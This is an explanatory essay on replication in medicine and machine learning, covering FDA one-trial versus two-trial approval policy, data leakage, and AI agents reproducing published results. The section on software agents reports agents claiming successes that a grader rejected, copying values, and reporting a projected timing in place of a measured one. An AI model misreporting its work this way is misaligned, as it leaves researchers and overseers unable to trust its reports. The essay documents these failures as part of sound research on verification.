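Both projects examined famous papers, but the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a coalition of 56 laboratories that reported in 2025, sampled ordinary biomedical papers from Brazil. It focused on three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, and a maze for studying anxiety in rodents. Of the 47 experiments with valid repeats, between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the repeats. Poor replicability therefore extends beyond famous papers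 in competitive fields.

These projects show that a drug company that takes a published laboratory finding at face value will often start with a false or exaggerated claim, and that human trials have to do much of the work of separating treatments that work from those that don't. The projects cannot show how many treatments will work in people, because a result can replicate perfectly in mice and still fail in patients.

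### Famous trials and established practices

In a second paper from 2005, published in *JAMA*, Ioannidis followed up 49 clinical studies that other researchers had each cited more than 1,000 times. Forty-five of them claimed that a treatment worked. He looked for later studies that were larger or better controlled:

| What later research found | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A similar effect | 20 | 44% |
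| A weaker effect | 7 | 16% |
| No effect, or the opposite | 7 | 16% |
| Nobody had properly tested the claim again | 11 | 24% |

Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without random assignment, but only nine of the 39 from randomised trials. The best-known example of a non-randomised finding that was later contradicted is hormone therapy after the menopause. In a study of American nurses, women taking oestrogen had about 44% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken hormones. When the Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen with progestin or a placebo, the hormone group had 29% more coronary heart disease than the placebo group. The results may have differed because women who choose to take hormones tend to be healthier and wealthier to begin with, though the trial also tested a different pill, mostly in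 older women.

Doctors also adopt treatments that nobody has tested rigorously. In 2013, a team led by the cancer doctor Vinay Prasad published a survey of ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which included 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found that the practice was worse than a simpler or older alternative, or no better, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. In 2019, Prasad and other colleagues reported 396 such reversals among about 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals.

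Like the 35% for reanalysed trials, the 40% comes largely from cases that researchers already doubted, so it does not mean that two in five medical practices are useless. Many of the practices had also spread without a good trial. The surveys therefore support running at least one rigorous trial more strongly than they support running two.

A plausible mechanism may not be enough to show that a treatment works. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo.

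### The arithmetic of two trials

In the 1960s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to expect two successful trials from a company before approving its drug, according to BioPharma Dive. A 1962 law required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency generally took the plural to mean at least two.

At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of trials of inert drugs will produce a false positive, and half of those will suggest harm. If companies tested 10,000 inert drugs once each, about 250 would appear to help patients. The chance that an inert drug appears to help in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000.

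That figure holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five and needs any two to succeed, the number of inert drugs that pass rises to about 59 in 10,000. Regulators therefore need to see the failed trials as well.

The rule also rejects some drugs that work. If each trial has 90% power, both will succeed only 81% of the time. A single large trial with a threshold of 0.000625 instead of 0.025 would let through just as few inert drugs as the pair. To keep 90% power, it would need about 1.9 times as many patients as one ordinary trial, slightly fewer than two trials need. If chance were the only source of error, the single large trial would be the better choice.

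As with the biased scoring in the walking experiment, a larger sample or an exact repeat will not correct a flaw in a trial's design. Suppose that patients can tell from a drug's side effects that they are not on the placebo, and that their expectations then improve their scores. If a shared flaw like this makes just 1% of inert drugs succeed in both trials, about 106 in 10,000 will pass instead of 6. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), therefore advises that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones. Its example is a diabetes drug tested once in patients who rely on diet and exercise and once in patients already taking other medicines, which would also show that the drug helps a wider range of people.

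### Aducanumab's twin trials

Even two identical trials can disagree. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 patients. Both measured decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. With data that arrived later, one of them turned out positive:

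| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in decline (negative favours the drug) | −0.39 points | +0.03 points |
| 95% interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.83 |
| Amyloid in the brain | Fell substantially | Fell substantially |

Biogen argued that fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose, because more of them had enrolled before the dosing rules changed, and that a few patients with unusually rapid decline had distorted the result. Both explanations are possible, but Biogen looked for them after seeing the data. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness in light of ENGAGE. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, based on the fall in amyloid, through a pathway that accepts an effect "reasonably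 likely" to predict a benefit. In 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

Chance could only just explain the disagreement. The two estimates differ by 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 0.21, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. Combining them gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, less than half the EMERGE estimate, with a p-value of about 0.10. The second trial showed how uncertain aducanumab's benefit was, though it did not prove that the drug was useless. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, regulators would have seen a significant clinical result supported by a clear biological effect.

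In 2022 a trial of lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, found that it slowed decline by 0.45 points on the same scale. This result makes a small benefit from aducanumab more plausible than it seemed in 2021, but doctors and patients had to decide before that evidence existed.

### The case for one trial

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a drug on the basis of one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence". By February 2026 Prasad was running the agency's centre for biological products and Martin Makary was FDA commissioner. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), they announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default standard.

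Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic of 250 and 6 in 10,000, but argue that it describes companies testing inert substances with little idea of how they might work. Today a company can often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the biology of the disease before a large trial begins. Prasad and Makary also point out that extra trials give false assurance if they all compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure the wrong outcome. They would rather reviewers concentrate on making one trial good. They estimate that a second trial costs between $30 million and $150 million. It also delays access to drugs that work, and the streptokinase trials show that patients can die because of such delays.

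Prasad and Makary's main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. It blocks the abnormal protein that drives the disease, and death rates later fell so sharply that the change is visible in national cancer statistics. Prasad and Makary reserve the right to require a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the outcome is short-term or indirect, or when the first trial has a weakness. Imatinib would have met one of these conditions, since blood counts are an indirect outcome, but it was convincing because its effect was large and its mechanism was clear.

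In practice, single trials were already common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. Since 2017, approvals have most often been supported by one study, though many drugs still had more. The data begin only a year before a law intended to speed up approvals took effect, so it is hard to tell whether the law caused the change. Cancer specialists have relied on single trials for much longer. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, one developer of cancer drugs recalls a debate in the 1990s about whether one trial or two were necessary, and says she has never run two since.

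Critics therefore asked what the announcement was for. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It’s Official*, noted that the agency had supported single-trial approvals since the late 1990s and thought the new policy appeared to undermine its commitment to patients. Prasad and Makary answer that defaults influence behaviour, and that companies were unsure when the agency would accept one trial. But if defaults are as powerful as they believe, the new one could also discourage reviewers from asking for a second trial when they need it. Kaplan is concerned that approvals based on fewer studies have weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials were also worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

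The claim that modern biology has made inert drugs rare is the weakest part of the argument. In 2017 the FDA published 22 case studies of drugs, vaccines and devices with promising phase 2 results that phase 3 trials did not confirm. Most did not work, and several were also unsafe. The products' developers had good biological reasons to expect success.

### A threshold that depends on the drug

The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance is more cautious than the February article. It describes one trial with confirmatory evidence and two or more trials as alternative ways to meet the legal standard, without calling either the default. A company planning a single trial has two main options. It can support an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials. These could test the same drug in a closely related disease, for example,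 or test similar drugs. Without such evidence, the trial itself must be "highly persuasive", and early research on the drug can then provide the confirmation.

To be highly persuasive, a trial should measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival, and find a convincing benefit. The FDA also wants a broad range of patients, little missing data, and supporting results on other outcomes and in important subgroups.

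The significance threshold for such a trial should depend on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. If scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, the usual threshold of 0.025 may let through too many false positives. The formula for updating a prior probability shows how much difference this makes. The table assumes that every trial has 90% power:

| Chance that the drug works, before any large trial | After one success at 0.025 | After two successes at 0.025 | Threshold at which one success gives 97% |
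|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 0.025 |
| 10% | 80% | 99% | 0.0028 |
| 2% | 42% | 96% | 0.0005 |

A second trial adds little protection against a fluke if the drug had an even chance of working to begin with. But a drug that started with a 2% chance is still more likely than not to be ineffective after a single success at the usual threshold. Several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had already failed when Biogen began its trials, so Alzheimer's drugs were much closer to the bottom of this table than the top.

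Nobody can look up a drug's prior probability. A company has good reason to be optimistic about its own product, and two reasonable reviewers might choose 10% and 40%. The FDA therefore tells companies to discuss a single-trial plan with the agency before the trial starts, but it does not provide a table of priors and thresholds. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that companies ask for examples and adds that the draft could shift the burden onto the agency to justify requiring a second trial.

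The agency may also accept a threshold looser than 0.025 when a drug treats a rare, fatal disease that has no other treatment. Wrongly rejecting such a drug would do more harm than wrongly rejecting others, even though it is no more likely to work. Many patients have also told the agency that they would accept more uncertainty in return for earlier access.

### What the agency's leaders said in July

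By July 2026 Makary and Prasad had both left the FDA, and it was unclear which of their announcements still counted as policy. Representative Diana DeGette had complained to the agency in a March letter that it was setting policy through journal articles and podcasts. The FDA's own regulations forbid it from using such channels to announce new expectations to the public for the first time.

Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, replied on 2 July in a letter that the House Energy and Commerce Committee has published. The letter concerns two other articles, one on a type of cancer therapy and one on treatments for very rare genetic conditions. He wrote that neither had communicated FDA policy. DeGette (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, hoped the reply would be a turning point towards transparency and consistency. The trade press took it as a retreat, as in RAPS's headline,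 *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) noted the irony of using a private letter to promise a return to formal channels.

Neither DeGette's letter nor the reply mentions the one-trial article, so it is wrong to say the agency has withdrawn the one-trial policy. The same reasoning seems to apply to that article, which also announced a new expectation in a journal. But the June draft now covers the subject through the proper process. In late August the FDA still listed the draft as "not for implementation", and according to Arnold & Porter the deadline for comments was 22 September. Until the agency issues a final version, its 1998 guidance remains in place. The 1997 law allows approvals based on one trial whichever guidance is in place.

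### When other evidence can replace a second trial

The FDA suggests that a second trial may be unethical after a well-run trial has shown a substantial reduction in deaths. The sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa shows the risk of relying on a single trial. In a trial of 1,690 patients published in 2001, 24.7% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 30.8% of those who received a placebo (p = 0.005). The FDA's advisers split 10 to 10, and the agency approved the drug for the most severely ill patients. Eli Lilly, its maker, later ran another trial with 1,697 patients, all of them in septic shock. In that trial, 26.4% of those who received the drug died, compared with 24.2% of those who received the placebo. Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011, ten years after its approval.

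If only benefits are counted, the first result met a threshold of about 0.0025, so it would have passed even the stricter test in the table for a drug with a 10% chance of working. But in van Zwet and Goodman's data, a trial with a p-value of 0.005 has only about an even chance of succeeding again in an identical repeat. A second trial may therefore still be needed after a very low p-value, especially when, as in sepsis, many earlier drugs have failed.

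Evidence about mechanism is most useful when a disease has a single known cause and the drug corrects it. The FDA's example is a defect in one gene or enzyme, and imatinib comes close to fitting it. The evidence is much weaker when the drug changes something that merely accompanies the disease. The heart drugs suppressed extra beats, torcetrapib raised HDL, and aducanumab removed amyloid in both trials, although patients benefited in at most one. Measuring the same biological effect again would have confirmed that each drug had that effect, but not that it helped patients.

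Records of untreated patients can be enough to show that a treatment works when the outcome is predictable and the effect is very large. Infants with the most severe common form of spinal muscular atrophy usually die or need permanent ventilation before age two. In a 2017 report on a gene therapy, all 15 treated infants were alive without permanent ventilation at 20 months, compared with 8% in an earlier group of untreated infants. Other differences between the two groups could hardly explain so large a gap, although they could easily explain a small one, such as 0.39 points on a dementia scale.

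Trials of similar drugs provide more general evidence, because they can show that changing a particular target benefits patients. Their errors are also likely to differ from the new trial's if other companies ran them with other patients and outcomes. If lecanemab's results had been available in 2020, they would have supported EMERGE better than the amyloid scans did. But they could not have settled whether aducanumab's own benefit was large enough to justify the brain swelling it caused in about a third of patients on the high dose.

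Early research on the drug itself is the least independent source of confirmation. A company decides to run a large trial partly on the basis of laboratory results and small trials, which have already raised the drug's prior probability. If reviewers use those results to justify a lenient threshold and then use them again as confirmation, they count the same evidence twice. The FDA's draft limits this problem by requiring a highly persuasive trial whenever early research is the only confirmation, but reviewers would still have to avoid double counting. They may also need a second trial to check for harms, because a trial large enough to show that a drug works can be too small or too short to reveal a rare or delayed harm.

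## Repeating results in computing and machine learning

An experiment in computing is often a program that anyone with the code, the data and a suitable machine can run again, whereas repeating a drug trial is slow and expensive. Even so, researchers often fail to reproduce published numbers in machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples. When they do reproduce the numbers, the paper's claim can still be false.

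A typical machine learning paper claims that a new method beats an older one on a benchmark, a shared collection of examples with known answers. The researchers train a model on some of the examples (the training set) and score it on the rest (the test set), which represent the new cases the model would handle in use.

### Why the same code gives different numbers

A training program usually starts from random settings and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the seed controls these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models with different scores.

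Fixing the seed does not always remove the variation. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, sometimes in a different order each time, and the order can change the total because computers round the result of each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. Rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can grow because every step of training builds on the one before. A new version of a software library may also change a default setting or stop the program from running.

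Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, measured this variation by having five people independently rerun experiments from recent papers on separate servers. They kept 1,029 measurements for which the reruns were compatible with the published score. In almost a third of these, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five results was more than 10% of that score. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a published score as a single observation:

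Y = μ + D + ε

Here Y is the score from one run, μ is the average score the experiment would give if run as described, D is the shift caused by departing from that description, and ε is random variation. Averaging more runs reduces the uncertainty due to ε but does not reduce D.

Suppose a new method scores 0.8 points higher than an old one, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point across runs. The standard error of the difference is √(1/n + 1/n), where n is the number of runs per method.

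| Runs per method | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 3.1 | 0.003 |

With three runs of each method, a gain of this size could easily be luck. The researchers would need about 25 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain that size, which is practical for a small model but not for one that takes weeks to train.

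Selective reporting makes the problem worse. If researchers compare the best of ten runs of their own method with a single run of the old one, they will find an average gain of about 1.5 points even if the two methods are equally good. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) suggest in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* that such cherry-picking may explain some results that nobody else can reproduce.

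Training with more random seeds also cannot correct for an unrepresentative test set. If a model classifies 80% of 1,000 test images correctly, the random choice of images gives its score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, however many times researchers retrain it. Testing two methods on the same images cancels part of this error, but the comparison still depends on which images were chosen.

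### How data leakage inflates a score

A researcher who fixes the seed and preserves the software may get exactly the same number every time, but so would a researcher whose code contains a mistake. The best-documented mistake of this kind is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its measured performance. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the term more broadly, to include test sets that don't represent the cases a claim is about. They distinguish eight types. An invented hospital team that wants to predict which patients will develop high blood pressure could make all eight mistakes:

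| Type of leakage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scores the model on the patients it learned from |
| Preparing all the data together | Fills in missing weights using every patient's records, then splits the patients into two sets |
| Choosing inputs with all the data | Picks the 20 most predictive blood tests using every patient, including those in the test set |
| Duplicates | Puts two copies of one patient's record in different sets |
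| Illegitimate inputs | Lets the model see who takes blood pressure drugs |
| Time | Trains the model on 2024 records and tests it on 2020 records |
| Related cases | Puts different visits by the same patient in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | Leaves out borderline patients, who are the hardest to classify |

The mistake with blood pressure drugs comes from a real study. A doctor would not have information about drug use before diagnosing a new patient, and having it makes the prediction trivial.

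Choosing inputs with all the data can make a model seem far more accurate than it is, even though the mistake looks more innocent. In the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie and colleagues simulate 50 patients, half of them ill, with 5,000 measurements that have nothing to do with the illness. The analyst picks the 100 measurements that best match the diagnoses of all 50 patients, and then holds some patients back to test the model. The model appears to be wrong 3% of the time, but it would be wrong half the time on new patients because the measurements can't predict the illness. To avoid this error, the analyst must set the test patients aside first and choose the measurements using only the others.

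Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews of such errors, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, so they don't measure how common leakage is. Most of the original reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed errors. But they also chose where to look, and a single review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, accounts for almost a quarter of the 648.

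Political scientists had reported in leading journals that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on civil war prediction. Four of them made this comparison, and all four had leakage. One research team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two other papers reused a dataset prepared this way, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

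Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by examining the code and data to see what the original researchers had done. Reading the papers or rerunning the code unchanged would not have exposed them. Sharing code and data therefore helps most when someone examines the files instead of just running them.

### Reproducing papers by hand

Before AI systems could do much of the work, most evidence on reproducibility came from people who spent months or years on a few papers. In 2019 the computer scientist Edward Raff reported his attempts to implement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. He describes the work in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. He counted an attempt as a success if he confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that clear writing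 was the best predictor of success, and that the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Authors who answer questions may also have done more careful work, so their help may not explain the whole increase.

Raff's criterion allowed for small differences in the numbers. In 2021 Anya Belz and colleagues reviewed reproductions in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and compared each original score with the new one. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) reports that only 14% of the pairs matched exactly and that the new score was worse in 59%, which leaves 27% in which it was better. If random variation were the only cause, better and worse scores should have been about equally common. Worse scores were about twice as common, which suggests that researchers tend to publish their luckier runs, although some of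 the people repeating the work may also have missed details that the original researchers knew.

Access to the code and data did not guarantee success. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a 2024 replication study, cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers that had shared both. The attempt succeeded for only two of them.

### What software agents can reproduce

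Software agents are AI systems that can install programs, write and run code, and fix errors with little human help. They can now attempt thousands of reproductions in weeks. Their success rate depends on what the original researchers released and which results the agents are asked to reproduce.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They decided in advance how closely an agent had to match each result. A separate language model then graded each attempt using its logs and output files, because the agents' reports were unreliable. In 400 attempts, the agents reported 128 successes, but the grader confirmed 73.

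| What the authors had released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the code, train the model if necessary and run the experiment | 15% |

In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the allowed range. No human repeated these experiments, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell the agents' mistakes from ordinary variation between runs or errors in the papers. Other failures were clearly the agents' own. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. Lack of computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used an average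 of 29% of their allowance.

Agents in 2026 could exceed the 41%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and gave each agent only one attempt at each paper.

Wang and colleagues did test Claude and Gemini models, and found much higher success rates on 387 experiments from 36 papers. Given the paper and the original code, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 68% of the measurements and Claude Opus 5 recovered 89%. But these rates cover only the 1,029 measurements that people had already matched, out of the 1,463 that Wang and colleagues started with. For 12.5% of the 1,463, the experiment ran but gave incompatible numbers. Missing files or faulty code blocked another 12.7%, and the other unmatched measurements needed too much computing power or restricted access. If Opus 5 had failed on everything the people could not match, its success rate across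 all 1,463 would have been about 63%.

Wang and colleagues also had Opus 5 prepare an improved package for each paper, with repaired code, installation instructions, a script to launch each experiment and a guide explaining every choice. With these packages, all four models tested recovered between 91% and 95% of the measurements. One paper, for example, did not explain how to combine several distances into a single score. An agent working from the original files added them and got 60, while an agent with the guide averaged them and got the correct answer of 15. A fault in another paper's code labelled all 10,000 test images as the same kind of object. The packages cost about $140 per paper to prepare, excluding computing time, so they make most sense for papers that many people will want to build on.

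An agent can also report a matching number without making the measurement correctly. In one evaluation, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 869 measurements using the original code, but an automated auditor rejected 173 of them for problems such as copying a value or measuring something else. In a timing experiment, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its projection for the full dataset. Both numbers fell within the accepted range, so the substitution was visible only in the execution records.

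That range can be wide. If the five human results have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, an agent succeeds by coming within about 3 points of their average. This sensibly allows for variation between runs, but an agent could reproduce both methods' scores in the earlier example without showing whether the 0.8-point gain was real. When Wang and colleagues used a narrower range, success with the original code fell to between 48% and 82%.

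*PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a system for giving researchers feedback on their papers, reports a far lower rate. Of 167 planned reproductions of results from papers at ICML, another leading conference, 132 ran but only 19 gave the reported number. Wang and colleagues' agents worked from a list of results people had already reproduced, but this system did not.

### Mistakes by the checkers

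Coding agents make it easy to accuse a paper of being wrong, so errors by the people and programs doing the checking matter more than before. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face invited volunteers to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents, one claim at a time (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*). According to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully.

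Some of the falsifications identified real errors, including a flawed theorem and a program that did not calculate what the paper described. Several authors confirmed problems and began to correct them. Other falsifications proved wrong on review. The organisers withdrew one accusation after discovering that the volunteers had compared running times in different units. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

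A smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, had people review the agents' complaints before sending them to authors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how agents checked 133 tables and figures in 36 accepted papers, with 30 minutes for each. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 gave the authors nothing to fix, for example because the experiment needed more than 30 minutes or used private data. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that needed correction or explanation. The conference sent authors 20 issues across ten papers and eventually closed them all, although some results remained unverified.

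As in SCORE, a failed run is therefore weak evidence against a paper until someone has found out why it failed.

### Checklists, badges and checks after publication

Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility mostly by asking authors to document their work. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019, and three other leading conferences had done the same by 2023. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. It found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

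The checklists do not seem to have caused this rise, which began years earlier. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences, for a total of 35 trends. Only 15 improved faster after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline, about as many as chance would produce. The clearest exception was that more authors described their hardware, especially at NeurIPS. This test could miss a modest benefit, because growth has to slow once most authors follow a practice.

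Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same decade. In an earlier study, researchers had reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data and five of 15 with open data only. Coakley and colleagues applied these success rates to the whole field, without rerunning any experiments. The rate for open code and data is based on only seven papers and could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%, so the trend in sharing is much better established than the trend in reproducibility.

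Code sharing may also have started to decline. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied five conferences, a set that partly overlaps with Coakley and colleagues', and found that the proportion of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025. They put the recent level at 40% to 50%, compared with Coakley and colleagues' 69% for 2024. One likely reason for the gap is that Coakley and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned a link to code, and some of those links lead to pages that have displayed "code coming soon" for more than a year.

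Documentation can help people who try to use it. Momeni and colleagues watched 47 people try to run methods from computational social science. Those with improved instructions made fewer errors in handling the files, and those who also had a ready-made software environment succeeded most often and finished fastest. But the groups worked with different sets of files, so some may have had easier tasks. At STAI-X, Dong and colleagues repeated their checks of ten papers with the authors' checklists either completed or left blank. The agents flagged something for authors to act on in 58% of checks with completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. The completed checklists probably prevented some unnecessary complaints, but an author's explanation might also lead an agent to overlook a real problem.

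Since 2017 some ACM conferences and journals have awarded badges to papers after checking that their files are available, usable or sufficient to reproduce the results. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study which found that papers whose files were submitted for evaluation did not generally become more visible, though files with an availability badge were more likely to remain accessible in the long term. That is useful, but it does not show that badged results are more often correct.

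ACM's checks mostly happen before publication, when reviewers have little time. López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and conferences also accept verification reports from independent researchers at any time after publication. A paper could earn one badge when someone confirms its results with the authors' code, and another when someone confirms them with new code written from the paper's description. Code that an agent translated from the authors' code into another programming language would not count as new. Partial attempts would earn no badge, so readers could not tell whether a paper without one had failed a check or had never been checked. This would recreate some of the publication bias that replications are supposed to correct.

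The reports would need to be kept somewhere permanent. Papers with Code, a popular website that linked papers to programs and benchmark scores, disappeared in mid-2025, and some of its records are lost. NeurIPS made reproducibility papers an official part of its programme in 2026, so researchers at least have a recognised place to publish them.

Hicsonmez and colleagues consider full reproduction unrealistic for many papers and suggest a lighter check. Authors would submit the automatic logs of their experiments and the model's raw predictions, and a reviewer would recalculate the scores. Five experienced reviewers who tried recalculating scores took about five minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. The check would catch errors in calculating or copying a score, but Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that it would not reliably detect data leakage or forged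 predictions.

### From a recovered number to a method that works

Even an exact reproduction confirms only what happened on one benchmark. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study of 18 algorithms from leading conferences. Only seven could be reproduced, and simple methods could outperform six of those. The original researchers had apparently compared their algorithms with weak alternatives, and reproducing their scores would not have revealed this.

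A benchmark can also become less reliable with repeated use. When thousands of researchers use the same test set for years and publish whatever scores best, their methods may end up suited to those particular examples. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that image recognition researchers had relied on for most of a decade. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran existing models on it. This was a replication in the sense used for psychology experiments, with the models corresponding to the treatment and the photographs to the participants.

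Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the models ranked in almost the same order as on the old ones, and the gaps between them were slightly larger. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost much of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the fall to an error in how Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones. The team had asked people whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and selected new photographs with the same rate of agreement as the old ones. Only a few people judged each photograph, so some unclear ones scored well by luck and entered the new test set. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point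 drop remained unexplained. The first replication's ranking was therefore correct, but its measure of difficulty was noisy, which exaggerated the fall.

New photographs of the same kinds of object are still a mild test. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues went further by adapting 16 ImageNet models to 12 other sets of images. Models that scored higher on ImageNet usually did better on the other sets too, but training on ImageNet first brought little benefit for two small sets that required fine distinctions.

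A change in the data can matter much more in medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays but did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced the images in subtly different ways. Rerunning the code on the first hospital's X-rays could have reproduced the original score but would not have revealed this problem, so the second hospital needed to test the models on its own patients' X-rays.

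## What it means when a repeat agrees or disagrees

When a model fails on a second hospital's X-rays, its developers can blame the model or the second hospital's machines. Similarly, whenever a repeat fails, the original claim may be wrong or the people repeating the work may have made a mistake. Agreement is ambiguous too, since two studies can share an error. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that when scientists are looking for something nobody has detected before, further experiments cannot settle such disputes on their own.

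### Weber's gravitational waves

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when massive bodies accelerate. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, suspended large aluminium bars and fitted them with sensors. A passing wave should make a bar vibrate very faintly. Heat and traffic also make it vibrate, so Weber looked for pulses that exceeded a threshold in two bars at the same time.

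In 1969 he reported such coincidences between detectors about 1,000 km apart. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) reports that he thought it incredibly unlikely that they were all accidental. The pulses also seemed to vary with the position of the stars overhead, as they would if they came from somewhere in the Galaxy. In 1972 the physicists William Press and Kip Thorne called his evidence "fairly convincing", according to *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2019).

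About ten groups tried to repeat Weber's result, and none confirmed it. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes some of the attempts. Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories ran a more sensitive detector at 710 Hz for three months and recorded no events. James Levine and Richard Garwin at IBM found nothing at 1,695 Hz. By 1975 almost everyone in the field had concluded that Weber had not detected gravitational waves, although he never agreed.

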